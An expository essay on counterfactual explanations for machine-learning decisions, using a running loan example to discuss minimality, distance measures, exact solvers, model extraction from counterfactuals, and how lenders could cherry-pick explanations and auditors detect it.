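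Pre-emption creates a more serious problem for people who want to contest a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and whose applications for low-skill service jobs failed after he took personality tests. They find it hard to see how he could have a case unless better test results would have got him an interview. But if the software discarded everyone with a low test score before reading anything else, and Behm also lacked some required experience, better results alone would have made no difference, even though the test was what rejected him. A counterfactual that changed both his score and his experience would show that the test was one of the software's criteria, which might be enough to start a review. But the same counterfactual would be true if the software had checked experience first and never reached his test score.

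## Whether the reported change is the smallest

A single run of the model can refute the claim that the reported change is the smallest, if the model approves an application closer to Ana's than the one with an income of 40. But a few refusals don't prove the claim, because the bank could try incomes of 39, 38 and 37, get three refusals, and still miss a closer application that the model would approve, such as one with a slightly higher income and a slightly lower debt.

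The claim also has no definite meaning until the bank says how it measures the size of a change.

### How the search runs

Wachter and colleagues look for the closest counterfactual by solving

> min over *x*′, max over *λ*: *λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the factual input, *x*′ is the changed input, *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the changed input, *y*′ is the target score, and *d* is the distance between the two inputs. The parameter *λ* sets how heavily missing the target score counts relative to distance.

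The search starts from a random *x*′. It calculates how a slight change in each feature would affect the total, moves every feature a little in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this until no small change lowers it further. If the score is still too far from the target, the search increases *λ* and continues. Neural networks are trained in much the same way, except that training adjusts the network's weights rather than its input.

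The method needs a model whose score changes smoothly. The bank's rule only approves or refuses, so raising Ana's income from 34 to 35 doesn't change the output and gives the search no direction to follow. Decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, have the same problem.

Even with a smooth score, the search can stop at a change that isn't the smallest. Suppose the bank replaces its rule with a score that climbs steeply around an income of 40 and around savings of 15, and the search starts at Ana's income of 34 with savings of 20. Reducing savings towards her actual 9 shortens the distance, so the search lowers them to about 15, where the score starts to drop. Lowering savings further would lose the approval, and raising income slightly would add distance without improving the score. The search stops here, even if an income of 40 is much closer to Ana's actual figures.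 This is a *local minimum*, a point that is better than everything right around it but not the best overall.

Wachter and colleagues knew about this problem, so they ran the search from several random starting points and kept the best result. That makes a bad answer less likely, but a better result may still exist. Vidal and Ferry (2026) warn in their survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, that such searches can return changes much larger than necessary, or find no counterfactual when one exists.

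### Smallest by which distance?

To compare a change in income with a change in savings, Wachter and colleagues divide each by a measure of how much that feature varies in the data. Their measure is the *median absolute deviation*, or MAD. To get it for income, one finds the median income, works out how far each person's income is from it, and takes the median of those differences. The distance is then the sum over all features:

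> *d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ′| / MADₖ

In raw units Ana's two options tie, because each adds 6. Suppose the MAD among the bank's applicants is 10 for income and 3 for savings. The income change then has size 6/10 = 0.6 and the savings change 6/3 = 2.0, so the income change is smaller. But suppose the bank divides by the standard deviation instead, which is 12 for income and 20 for savings. The sizes are then 0.5 and 0.3, and the savings change is smaller. The same group of applicants could have all four figures. If most have modest savings and a few have a great deal, those few raise the standard deviation but hardly affect the MAD, which is why Wachter and colleagues prefer the MAD.

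Depending on which distance it uses, the bank could truthfully tell Ana that the smallest sufficient change is raising her income or that it is raising her savings. Neither distance reflects how hard the change would be for her.

Wachter and colleagues tried three distances on their network for predicting law students' first-year grades. For five students, they asked what would have to change for the predicted grade to be average. The network used a student's earlier grade average, entrance-test score and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. At first the search treated race as an ordinary number and returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −1.0, so they ran it twice for each student, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the closer result. The table gives the grade average followed by the test score.

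| Student | Squared changes, not scaled | Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | Absolute changes, scaled by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 39.0, white | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 3.7, 48.0, white | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3.3, 28.0, black | 5.3, 28.9, white | 3.4, 33.4, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
| 2.4, 28.5, black | 4.8, 29.4, white | 2.6, 35.7, white | 2.4, 35.8, white |
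| 2.7, 18.3, white | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

Without scaling, the search tended to change the grade average, because grades cover a much narrower range than test scores and even an absurd change in them is numerically small. It returned averages of −1.6 and 8.4 on a scale that normally ends at about 4. Scaling by the standard deviation fixed this, and with the MAD distance the grade average did not change.

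The network is the same in all three columns, and all fifteen answers lie close to one straight line, along which an extra point of grade average makes up for about 2.6 points on the test. Each distance gives a different point on that line. Squaring favours spreading a change over several features, since two changes of 1 add up to 2 while a single change of 2 counts as 4. With absolute changes, both total 2, so the smallest total usually comes from changing only the feature where a change of a given size has the most effect. Wachter and colleagues want this because people find an explanation with one or two changes easier to follow.

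The same effect appears in a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019) studied one trained on census data. The closest counterfactual changed the person's age in 20% of cases when they measured distance by adding up the changes, and in 84% when they counted only the largest single change. When they ruled out changes to age for the people affected, the closest remaining counterfactual was on average about twice as far away by the added-up distance. So whether a change is the smallest depends on how distance is measured and which changes the bank allows.

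### Closest and irreducible counterfactuals

Fernández-Loría and colleagues call an explanation *irreducible* if it meets their condition against superfluous features. "With an income of 60 you would have got the loan" is irreducible because it changes only one feature, but an income of 60 is 20 more than Ana needs.

A closest counterfactual is irreducible if each additional changed feature increases the distance, because undoing an unnecessary change would give a closer valid counterfactual.

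*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) discusses a stricter condition, under which changing only some of the selected features could not change the decision, whatever values they took. A set of features that meets this condition may still not be the smallest that would change the decision. Suppose the bank also approved applicants with Ana's level of debt if they had both a guarantor and a permanent job, and Ana had neither. She would need both, so the pair meets the condition, even though she could also be approved by raising her income alone.

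Ignatiev and colleagues also question whether a single closest counterfactual is enough. Their explanation covers every nearest input with a different outcome. This follows the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, on whose account "if A had been true, B would have been true" requires B to hold in all the closest situations in which A is true. If distance is just the number of features changed, Ana's explanation would be "with an income of at least 40 or savings of at least 15". For a complicated model, the list can be exponentially long, or infinite. They also offer an alternative that takes less computation. It lists some features to change and some to keep, and guarantees the new decision whatever the values of the others. For instance, with an income of 40 and her debt still at 12, Ana would get the loan whatever her savings. This covers many more applications than an ordinary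 counterfactual, but it doesn't establish that 40 is the lowest sufficient income.

### Proving that nothing is closer

Anyone who can read the bank's rule can prove the minimality claim in a few lines. Every application the model approves has an income of at least 40 or savings of at least 15. With the MADs above, raising Ana's income to 40 takes a change of at least 0.6, and raising her savings to 15 takes at least 2.0. So the model refuses every application less than 0.6 away from hers. Exact methods automate this kind of argument for models too large to read.

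Karimi and colleagues' method, MACE, translates the model into a logical formula. Each path through a decision tree becomes a list of conditions and the decision at its end, and each unit of a simple neural network becomes a choice between two equations. MACE adds a formula requiring the new input to be within distance *δ* of the factual input, then passes both formulas to a *solver*, a program that either finds an input satisfying all the conditions or proves that none exists.

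MACE then narrows *δ* by repeatedly halving its range. Suppose the bank already knows Ana's savings counterfactual, at distance 2.0, and asks whether the model approves anything within 1.0 of her application. The solver finds such an application. It proves there is none within 0.5. It finds one within 0.75 and within 0.625, but none within 0.5625. After five questions, the smallest sufficient change lies between 0.5625 and 0.625. About ten more questions would make that range a thousand times narrower.

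The lower figure is a *certificate* that no application within 0.5625 of Ana's gets the loan. It covers combinations that nobody entered, such as an income of 36 with savings of 10, which is about 0.53 away. This claim is as exact as the output claim, though it covers infinitely many applications rather than two.

Karimi and colleagues compared MACE with three other methods, using 500 people with unfavourable decisions for each model. MACE's counterfactuals were closer on average by 70.2% on income data, 75.4% on credit data and 21.1% on reoffending data. These averages combine very different comparisons. One competing method picks the most similar person in the data who got the other decision, and it was the only one of the three that could handle the neural network. Against a method designed for linear models, MACE's advantage on the income data was only 3% to 5% when distance was the sum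 of the changes. The comparison didn't include Wachter and colleagues' search, so the figures don't show how far that search falls short.

Precision also mattered. For the random forest on the credit data, with the same distance, MACE's answers were 61% closer than the most similar real person when it stopped halving at 0.001, and 97% closer when it stopped at 0.00001. Many of these people were extremely close to the decision boundary. Karimi and colleagues note that a counterfactual of this kind might tell someone that a few dollars would have reversed the decision. They attribute this to the model and not to the method, and suggest that developers could use it to find fragile models. (Searches for such tiny changes also produce adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a model.)

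For a neural network with two hidden layers of ten units each, MACE took between a minute and three hours on average to produce one explanation at the coarsest precision, and up to twelve hours at the finest.

### What size of model exact methods can handle

Exact methods have improved most for tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, which are among the most accurate models for records like a bank's. Every test in a tree compares a feature with a threshold, so the thresholds divide all possible inputs into boxes, and every input in a box gets the same decision. The bank's rule has one threshold for each of its three features, so it has eight boxes. It approves the inputs in three of them, and the closest counterfactual is the nearest point in those three. A real ensemble has far too many boxes to list. *Integer programming* instead uses equations and yes-or-no variables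 to describe an unknown input's route through every tree, then minimizes its distance from the original input while ruling out large groups of routes at once.

Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, compared four exact methods on ten datasets. Their standard model had 100 trees, each applying at most five tests to a case. Integer programming and their new constraint-programming method both proved their answers optimal for more than 99% of cases within a 15-minute limit. On random forests that average the trees' scores, the new method's median time per explanation ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across the datasets, against 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for integer programming. The new method also slowed down less in tests on ensembles of up to 500 trees. MACE was fastest in only one of 3,380 comparisons.

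Preparing the model in advance saves even more time. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) computes the boxes once and indexes them by location. For each person, the search skips any group of boxes whose nearest edge is farther away than the best counterfactual found so far. With 100 trees of the same depth, it found provably closest counterfactuals in times ranging from a few milliseconds to a fraction of a second. The datasets had at most 23 features, and in the worst case the number of boxes grows exponentially with tree depth.

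Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, review proofs that finding the closest counterfactual is easy for linear models and single decision trees but NP-hard for tree ensembles and common neural networks. For NP-hard problems, no known algorithm is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. They also prove that when all features are yes-or-no, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best value of Wachter and colleagues' objective, unless all NP-hard problems of this type turn out to be easy. Whether such a guarantee is possible for continuous features, such as income, is largely open. These results concern the worst case, and the experiments on tree ensembles show that ordinary cases can be much easier.

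For neural networks, the tools come from software verification. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) calls a verifier complete if it can always either prove that no change within a given radius alters the output or find a counterfactual within that radius. MACE uses its solver for the same check, so running a complete verifier at different radii would certify a closest counterfactual in the same way.

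All these methods need the model itself, so the bank has to give the solver access to it. The solver's version of the model must also match the software the bank runs. An auditor who can only submit applications may be able to refute the claim that the reported change is the smallest, but can't certify it. Ana can benefit from a certificate without seeing the model.

Because finding the closest counterfactual can take so much computation, Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for one that is good enough to be useful. But Khouna and colleagues warn that approximate methods for tree ensembles can return changes more than ten times larger than necessary, and that one applicant can get nearly the smallest change while another gets one far larger than it needs to be. If Ana's change were ten times larger than necessary, she would be told that she would have got the loan with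 an income of 94. Running the model on that income would confirm this, and only a search for a closer counterfactual would reveal that 40 was enough.

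## What counterfactuals leave out, and how much several of them reveal

Suppose the bank proves that no smaller change would have been enough and writes to Ana: "With an income of 40 you would have got the loan." The statement is exact, but she can't tell from it that savings of 15 would also have worked. Given her other figures, an income of 40 is sufficient for approval but not necessary. She also can't tell that the bank has a debt limit. Her debt of 12 is already under the limit of 20, so lowering it would not help, and a second letter about savings wouldn't mention debt either. Under a rule made of thresholds, a closest counterfactual includes only features on which the applicant falls short.

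The debt limit did not affect the decision to refuse Ana, since the model would have refused her even with no debt. But she would want to know about the limit before borrowing 10 to retrain. The bank could reveal it by explaining approvals as well as refusals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. An applicant with an income of 60, savings of 5 and debt of 19 would then learn that the bank would have refused him if his debt had been slightly above 20.

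### Features that never come up

An omission is more serious when the missing feature is race or gender. As with Wachter and colleagues' law students, a counterfactual can leave race unchanged even though the model uses it. In some models, a protected attribute affects decisions but never appears in any closest counterfactual. Suppose the bank requires an income of 40 from men and 45 from women, and its distance measure counts a change of gender as 1 and a change of 10 in income as 1. A woman with an income of 34 could get the loan by raising her income to 45, a distance of 1.1. She could also get it by changing her gender and raising her income to 40, a distance of 1.6. Changing gender always adds 1 to the distance, while the lower income requirement reduces it by at most 0.5. So no refused woman's closest counterfactual will mention gender, even though the bank treats women worse.

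This can happen without the bank deliberately hiding anything. An auditor could expose the rule by entering the same application, with an income of 42, once as a man's and once as a woman's. Comparing men's and women's letters would also help, because the letters to women would give a higher income.

Customers who compare their cases can also suspect unfairness when the bank applied the same rule to everyone. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022) describes a customer whose bank tells her to raise her income from 500 to 700 and reduce her open accounts from four to three. The bank approved a loan for another customer with an income of 500 and four accounts, because she differs in some other feature. The first customer will feel unfairly treated, since someone else got a loan without the changes she was told to make. Ana would be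 in the same position if a neighbour got a loan with an income of 34 and savings of 20.

Geng and colleagues, like Rudin, see an advantage in explanations that state a rule, such as "we refuse everyone with an income below 40 and savings below 15". Ana could see from this rule why her neighbour's case was different. They also prove that any rule that guarantees refusal must mention at least one feature that each valid counterfactual changes. Otherwise, an applicant could make a counterfactual's changes and still satisfy the rule, so the model would have to both approve and refuse the same application. Ana's two counterfactuals therefore show that any such rule for her case must mention both income and savings.

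Rules are much harder to verify than counterfactuals, because a rule covers every input that satisfies it. Geng and colleagues tested one method, which Rudin helped develop, that checks its rules only against recorded cases. On census income data, 97.4% of its rules had exceptions among the possible inputs, as did about 87% of the rules from another method, Anchor. Some of these exceptions may be combinations of features that no real person has. Geng and colleagues check a rule by searching for a counterfactual that leaves the rule's features unchanged, and they accept the rule only if they find none.

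### Explanations between people

People also leave most things out when they explain something. Tim Miller's 2019 review of social-science research on explanation found that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and that people answer such questions by picking one or two causes from many. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites Miller's review in noting that counterfactuals match how people naturally reason about cause and effect. By this standard the bank's letter is an ordinary explanation, and it would be unfair to demand that it be complete.

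This reply answers the complaint that any incomplete explanation is bad, but little else. Someone who says a car wouldn't start because the battery was flat can leave out the fuel, since everyone knows cars need fuel. Ana has no such background knowledge about the bank's model. A person can also choose a cause the listener doesn't know about, whereas the bank's software chooses the change with the smallest distance. And the reply is about what suits a listener, while Rudin's complaint is about how much of the model an explanation conveys.

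In conversation, a listener who wants to know more can ask another question. Ana could similarly ask for more counterfactuals, and how much she would learn depends on what she already knows about the model.

### When one counterfactual is enough

Suppose a second bank uses a *linear* model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. It approves an application if

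> 2 × income + 2 × savings − debt ≥ 92

Ana's total is 68 + 18 − 12 = 74, so the bank refuses her. She knows the model is linear but doesn't know its weights. The bank gives her the closest counterfactual, which is an income of 38, savings of 13 and debt of 10. It measures closeness by *Euclidean distance*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The decision boundary of a linear model is flat, and with three features it is a plane. The shortest line from a point to a plane meets the plane at a right angle. To see why, call Ana's application *x*, the point where the perpendicular line meets the plane *x*′, and any other point on the plane *z*. By Pythagoras' theorem,

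> |*z* − *x*|² = |*x*′ − *x*|² + |*z* − *x*′|²

so *z* is farther from *x* than *x*′ is. Ana therefore knows that the boundary passes through her counterfactual and is perpendicular to the change, which is +4 in income, +4 in savings and −2 in debt. Only one plane fits:

> 4(income − 38) + 4(savings − 13) − 2(debt − 10) = 0

This simplifies to 2 × income + 2 × savings − debt = 92, which is the bank's exact boundary. Since the bank refused her, she also knows which side of the boundary gets approved, so she has learned the entire rule, including the role of debt, from one letter.

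*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) uses this fact to audit linear models. To find out whether a model uses a feature, the auditor asks for one closest counterfactual and checks whether the feature changed. An unchanged feature proves that the model ignores it, unlike in the gender example. This holds only if the bank is honest, its answer is exact and the feature can take any value, so it does not hold for a race entry coded as 0 or 1.

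Sparse counterfactuals, which change only one or two features, are easier to follow but reveal less about the model. If the second bank used the MAD distance instead, with the earlier MADs of 10 for income and 3 for savings and a MAD for debt below 20, Ana's closest counterfactual would change only her income, to 43. This gives her one point on the boundary but not the boundary's direction. The weight on debt could be zero or fairly large. Three points fix a plane, so she would need letters from two more applicants. An applicant with savings of 10 and Ana's debt would need an income of 42, and one with Ana's savings and a debt of 14 would need 44. From the three letters, she could work out that one unit of savings replaces one unit of income, and that two more units of debt require one more unit of income. For a linear model with 20 features, she would need 20 such letters.

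Most models have curved boundaries. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that the closest change is perpendicular to any smooth boundary, but if the boundary is curved, this gives its direction only at a single point. They also show that when the approved region is convex, meaning that it has no dents, the reconstruction error shrinks roughly in proportion to *n*^(−2/(*d* − 1)), where *n* is the number of counterfactuals and *d* is the number of features. With three features, doubling the number of counterfactuals halves the error. With 21 features, halving it takes about a thousand times as many.

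### Rebuilding a model from its counterfactuals

A few hundred counterfactuals can be enough to build a close copy of a model. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs did this in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) with neural networks trained on three datasets. They submitted inputs, collected each prediction along with one counterfactual, and trained a surrogate model on both. The table gives the percentage of new cases on which the surrogate's prediction matched the original's. The last column is for surrogates trained on predictions alone, with the number of queries in brackets.

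| Data | 100 queries | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | Predictions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 89 | 92 | 92–94 | 94–95 | 81 (8,059) |
| Reoffending | 87–89 | 90–91 | 92–93 | 92–94 | 71–85 (1,192) |
| Credit default | 97 | 98 | 98 | 98–99 | 89 (4,948) |

The last column probably makes counterfactuals look better than they are. On the income data, the surrogate trained on predictions alone classified 76% of people correctly, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone. It seems to have learned very little, and a better-trained surrogate might have come closer. But this also means that a surrogate can reach 81% agreement while learning almost nothing, so the rise from 81% to 94% is the more informative result. When Aïvodji and colleagues queried random inputs, without knowing what typical ones looked like, agreement on the income data reached only 84–86% after 1,000 queries.

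Dissanayake and Dutta improved on this method. Ordinary surrogate training treats a counterfactual like any other approved case and tends to leave some space between the boundary and the cases, which puts the boundary in the wrong place. Their training procedure accounts for counterfactuals lying close to the boundary. With 400 queries, and counterfactuals only for refusals, average agreement on realistic cases rose from 89–92% to 94–99% across four datasets. Sparse counterfactuals reveal less individually than Euclidean ones, but on the one dataset where they compared the two, there was almost no difference, with 95% agreement for each after 100 queries and 96% after 200.

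Counterfactuals can be used to copy a model built from decision trees exactly. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) start with the box of all possible inputs and ask for the closest counterfactual to its centre. They split the box at the counterfactual's values, then repeat this in each part. When a part contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same decision.

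Seven queries would be enough to recover the rule of Ana's original bank. Suppose incomes range from 0 to 100, and savings and debts from 0 to 50. The first query has an income of 50, savings of 25 and debt of 25, and the closest counterfactual lowers the debt to 20. The second query shows that the bank refuses everyone with debt above 20. The bank approves the third query, which is at the centre of the remaining region, and the closest counterfactual lowers income to just under 40 and savings to just under 15. Splitting the region at these values gives four parts, and one query in each confirms that the rule has no other thresholds.

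The worst case is 15 queries for three features with one threshold each, but about 50 billion for ten features with ten thresholds each. In experiments by Khouna and colleagues, real forests took far fewer queries, and the number grew more slowly than the size of the forest. Their method needs more access than an ordinary applicant gets, because the bank must return provably closest counterfactuals and search only within whatever box the attacker specifies.

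These results complicate the claim that counterfactuals let a company explain its decisions while keeping its model secret. A single counterfactual covers too little of the model to replace it, but a large enough collection can amount to a full copy. Even a full copy may be hard to understand, since the surrogates of Aïvodji and colleagues are neural networks and therefore black boxes too.

### When counterfactuals are uninformative

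Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with the set of models the recipient considers possible. Learning the decision in her own case rules out some of them, and learning the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation *informative* if it leaves a less complex set of models than the decision alone does.

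Their measure is *Rademacher complexity*, which is how well a set of functions can fit random labels:

> *R*ₙ(*F*) = average of [ max over *f* in *F* of (1/*n*) Σ *σ*ᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ) ]

One draws *n* inputs *x*ᵢ at random and assigns each a label *σ*ᵢ of +1 or −1 by coin toss. One then finds the function in *F* whose outputs best match the labels, and averages how well it matches them over many draws. If *F* can still match any labels, the recipient knows nothing about how the model treats other cases.

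By this measure, a counterfactual that is merely valid is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function, any differentiable function or a decision tree of any depth. Suppose Ana knows only that her bank's model is continuous, and she learns from her letter that the model would approve her at an income of 40 with the same savings and debt. A continuous function with that output at 40 can have any output at another point, so the model might still refuse her at 41. The letter does rule out models that refuse her at exactly 40, and Günther and colleagues call such an explanation "non-trivial". But random draws from a continuous range will practically never include that exact application, so the complexity of the set of remaining models stays the same. They report that this result holds for any number of such counterfactuals.

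The assumption of continuous ranges matters because if the bank records amounts in whole thousands, the exact application in Ana's letter has some chance of occurring, which makes the letter slightly informative.

The theorem is consistent with the reconstruction experiments, in which surrogates built from 100 counterfactuals reached 87–97% agreement with the original networks. The theorem covers models whose decisions can change arbitrarily often between two nearby applicants. The networks in the experiments evidently didn't change their decisions that often, and the surrogates worked because they were built on that assumption. But someone who has only the counterfactuals can't verify it. The experimenters knew how accurate the surrogates were because they could compare them with the original networks.

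Counterfactuals become informative again if the recipient knows enough about the model. It is enough to know that the model is a decision tree of limited depth, because the tree has a limited number of branches and must use one of them to fit the counterfactual. It is also enough to know a limit on how fast the score can change, if the bank reports the score at the counterfactual. If that score is 0.2 above the cutoff and can change by at most 0.1 per thousand euros, the model must approve every application less than 2 thousand euros away. It would also help Ana to know that more income or savings and less debt never hurt an applicant. She could then conclude from her letter that the model approves everyone with an income of at least 40, savings of at least 9 and debt of at most 12.

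A closest counterfactual is informative even without such knowledge, because it guarantees that the model refuses every application nearer to Ana's. Exact methods for tree ensembles do find the closest counterfactual with a guarantee, often within seconds, so Günther and colleagues go too far in dismissing this benefit on the grounds that practical software never guarantees it. However, Ana learns from the guarantee only about applications that would also have failed.

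The bank could instead describe the region in which its counterfactual holds, as on the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues proposed in 2026. In their example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, an applicant without savings gets a card advising him to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice remains valid for any larger amount as long as he doesn't open a checking account, and his housing and any other credits make no difference, but a change of job might. Ana could finally learn about the debt limit from a card showing that an income of 40 or more is enough, whatever her savings, as long as her debt is at most 20.

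### Counterfactuals about whole classes of inputs

A statement about everyone with certain characteristics is a different kind of counterfactual from the ones in Ana's letters. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, set out nine properties, or axioms, that a method for producing counterfactuals might have:

- Success: every decision gets at least one explanation.
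- Non-triviality: no explanation is empty.
- Equivalence: people with the same decision get the same explanations.
- Feasibility: an explanation contains only values that the person has.
- Coreness: it contains only values shared by everyone with that decision.
- Sceptical validity: changing exactly these values, in any way, changes the decision.
- Novelty: an explanation contains only values that the person lacks.
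- Strong validity: nobody with these values gets the original decision.
- Weak validity: giving the person these values changes her decision.

They show that different combinations of these axioms lead to five types of counterfactual. The table applies these types to Ana's refusal, with each feature reduced to yes or no: whether her debt is low enough, her income high enough and her savings high enough. It leaves out global reasons that contain more values than they need.

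| Type | Claim | Ana's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Nobody without these values gets this decision | None |
| Local necessary reason | If exactly these values of hers had been different, the decision would have changed | Low income; low savings; both |
| Global sufficient reason | Nobody with these values gets this decision | Acceptable debt and enough income; acceptable debt and enough savings |
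| Local sceptical sufficient reason | Nobody with these values gets this decision, and she has none of them | None |
| Local credulous sufficient reason | With these values, she would have got a different decision | Enough income; enough savings; both |

Ana's letters contain reasons of the last type, as do explanations from nearly all existing methods. The global sufficient reasons include debt, because enough income guarantees approval only for people whose debt is acceptable. Debt also appears in explanations of approvals, since acceptable debt is a global necessary reason for getting the loan.

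Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people best because they tend to be short and few. But Ana has local necessary reasons only because the table reduces her figures to yes or no. With actual amounts she has none, because an income other than 34 would not guarantee approval. The bank would also have refused her at 33.

They also prove that seven combinations of the axioms are impossible, all of which include success. Ana's case illustrates one of them. No method can give everyone an explanation that contains only new values and also holds for anyone who has those values. The only new values for Ana are enough income and enough savings, but the bank still refuses people who have both if their debt is too high. A method also can't give every refused applicant the same non-empty explanation using only values that none of them has. At this bank, every single value belongs to some refused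 applicant, so the explanation would have to be empty.

People can learn more about the model from counterfactuals about whole classes, but a single run of the model isn't enough to verify them. To check a global sufficient reason, the bank has to rule out every exception, and Amgoud and Cooper prove that this is computationally hard in general. Three yes-or-no features allow only eight possible applications, but 30 allow more than a billion.

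## Choosing among many true counterfactuals

The bank could truthfully tell Ana that its decision would have been different if her income had been 40, if her savings had been 15, or if her income had been 60. The model doesn't determine which of these the bank reports. A policy of reporting the closest counterfactual would select one only after someone had chosen how to measure distance, and that measure isn't part of the model.

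Rudin's main objection to counterfactuals is about this choice. She imagines an applicant who could have got a loan by cutting her debt by $5,000 and raising her savings by 50%, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. The bank should tell her about the change that is easier for her, but it doesn't know which one that is and would find it hard to get that information from her. She may not know either, since she could set out to get a raise and discover it is harder than she thought.

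This objection is about usefulness, and Rudin doesn't dispute that both statements are true. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that a model's features don't correspond neatly to things people can do, so someone has to make subjective choices about which features to mention. They warn that this gives decision makers "unchecked power". A bank might use it to keep an embarrassing counterfactual out of its letters.

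### How much the methods disagree

A bank has more counterfactuals to choose from if different search methods return different ones. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) compared ten counterfactual methods on 40 datasets. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each dataset, then explained 200 of each model's decisions with the ten methods, SHAP and Anchor. This produced 192,000 explanations.

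One study measured how much someone could control an explanation by choosing among the answers of ten counterfactual methods. On average, she could avoid 99.6% of the features, because at least one method left each of them unchanged. She could include 62% of the features with random forests and 63% with neural networks, though this varied from about 20% to 100% between datasets.

The 99.6% figure is less alarming than it looks. The sparsest method changed only about 15% of the features, so a bank using that method alone could already avoid the other 85%. The figure also measures whether each feature can be avoided on its own. To hide the role of gender, a bank may need a single counterfactual that avoids gender, marital status and any other features that hint at gender.

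Disagreement between methods with the same aim is harder to dismiss. Four of the ten methods aim only for closeness. With the random forests, the average share of features that one of these methods changed but the other three did not ranged from 36% to 62%, depending on the method. The four methods measure closeness differently and use searches that don't guarantee the closest answer. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) also notes that even very similar methods return significantly different counterfactuals.

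*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) compares the counterfactual explanations that different methods produced for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One method changed only the entry for his bank account, another changed only the entry for his other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including his sex. A bank could send him any of these and remain, in the paper's words, "technically correct".

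Brughmans and colleagues agree that none of the disagreeing answers is wrong, but they think counterfactuals make it easier to hide a feature than attributions do. SHAP gives every feature a number, so people would notice if gender were missing, but nobody expects a counterfactual to mention every feature. This criticism comes from inside the field, since Martens, one of the colleagues, helped introduce counterfactual explanations.

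### Cherry-picking against a stated rule

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) begins with a fictional lender called Bob, whose model uses income, gender and years worked. The model refuses Alice a loan, and Bob tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. Bob withheld the fact that she would also have got the loan as a man. He had said that he prefers explanations with fewer changes, and by that rule he should have reported the single change of gender.

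They define a provider's *specification* as the models and explanation methods it considers, together with a rule that ranks the resulting counterfactuals and breaks ties. They call an explanation *cherry-picked* if this rule does not rank it first.

The definition doesn't refer to gender or dishonesty. If Bob had announced a rule that ranks every change of gender last, the same letter could have ranked first, and by this definition he would not have been cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the rule is sound and that the provider fixed it without regard to the results. They don't try to settle which rules are fair.

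Bob can also choose his rule after looking at the candidates. In another of their examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. These are two of her five counterfactuals:

| Counterfactual | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The counterfactual that changes gender ranks first among all five if the rule is to change as few features as possible, but the other one ranks first if the rule is to minimize Euclidean distance, with income and age rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Both rules are standard, so Bob can send the letter he prefers and then cite the rule that supports it. Hinns and colleagues call this *omittance*, because he leaves out the rule he followed.

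### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues consider auditors with three levels of access. An auditor with *full procedural access* has the model, the code, the random seeds and the stated ranking rule, and can rerun everything. They tested this on the Adult dataset of American census records, with a random forest that predicted income. For each person they ran DiCE, a popular counterfactual method, with ten random seeds, which gave Bob ten candidates. He secretly avoided changes to sex, marital status and relationship (a person's role in the household).

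When Bob claimed to report the closest candidate, the auditor checked ten people and caught him, because some of his answers were not the closest. When he claimed to report the candidate with the fewest changes, checking the same ten people revealed nothing, because several candidates often tied and he could pick a harmless one. Among the first 100 people, only 8 of his explanations changed more features than the best candidate did.

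If 8 in 100 cases expose Bob, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 43% chance of missing them all, but checking 50 lowers that chance to below 2%. The other 92 explanations would pass the check, although Bob chose them by the hidden rule too.

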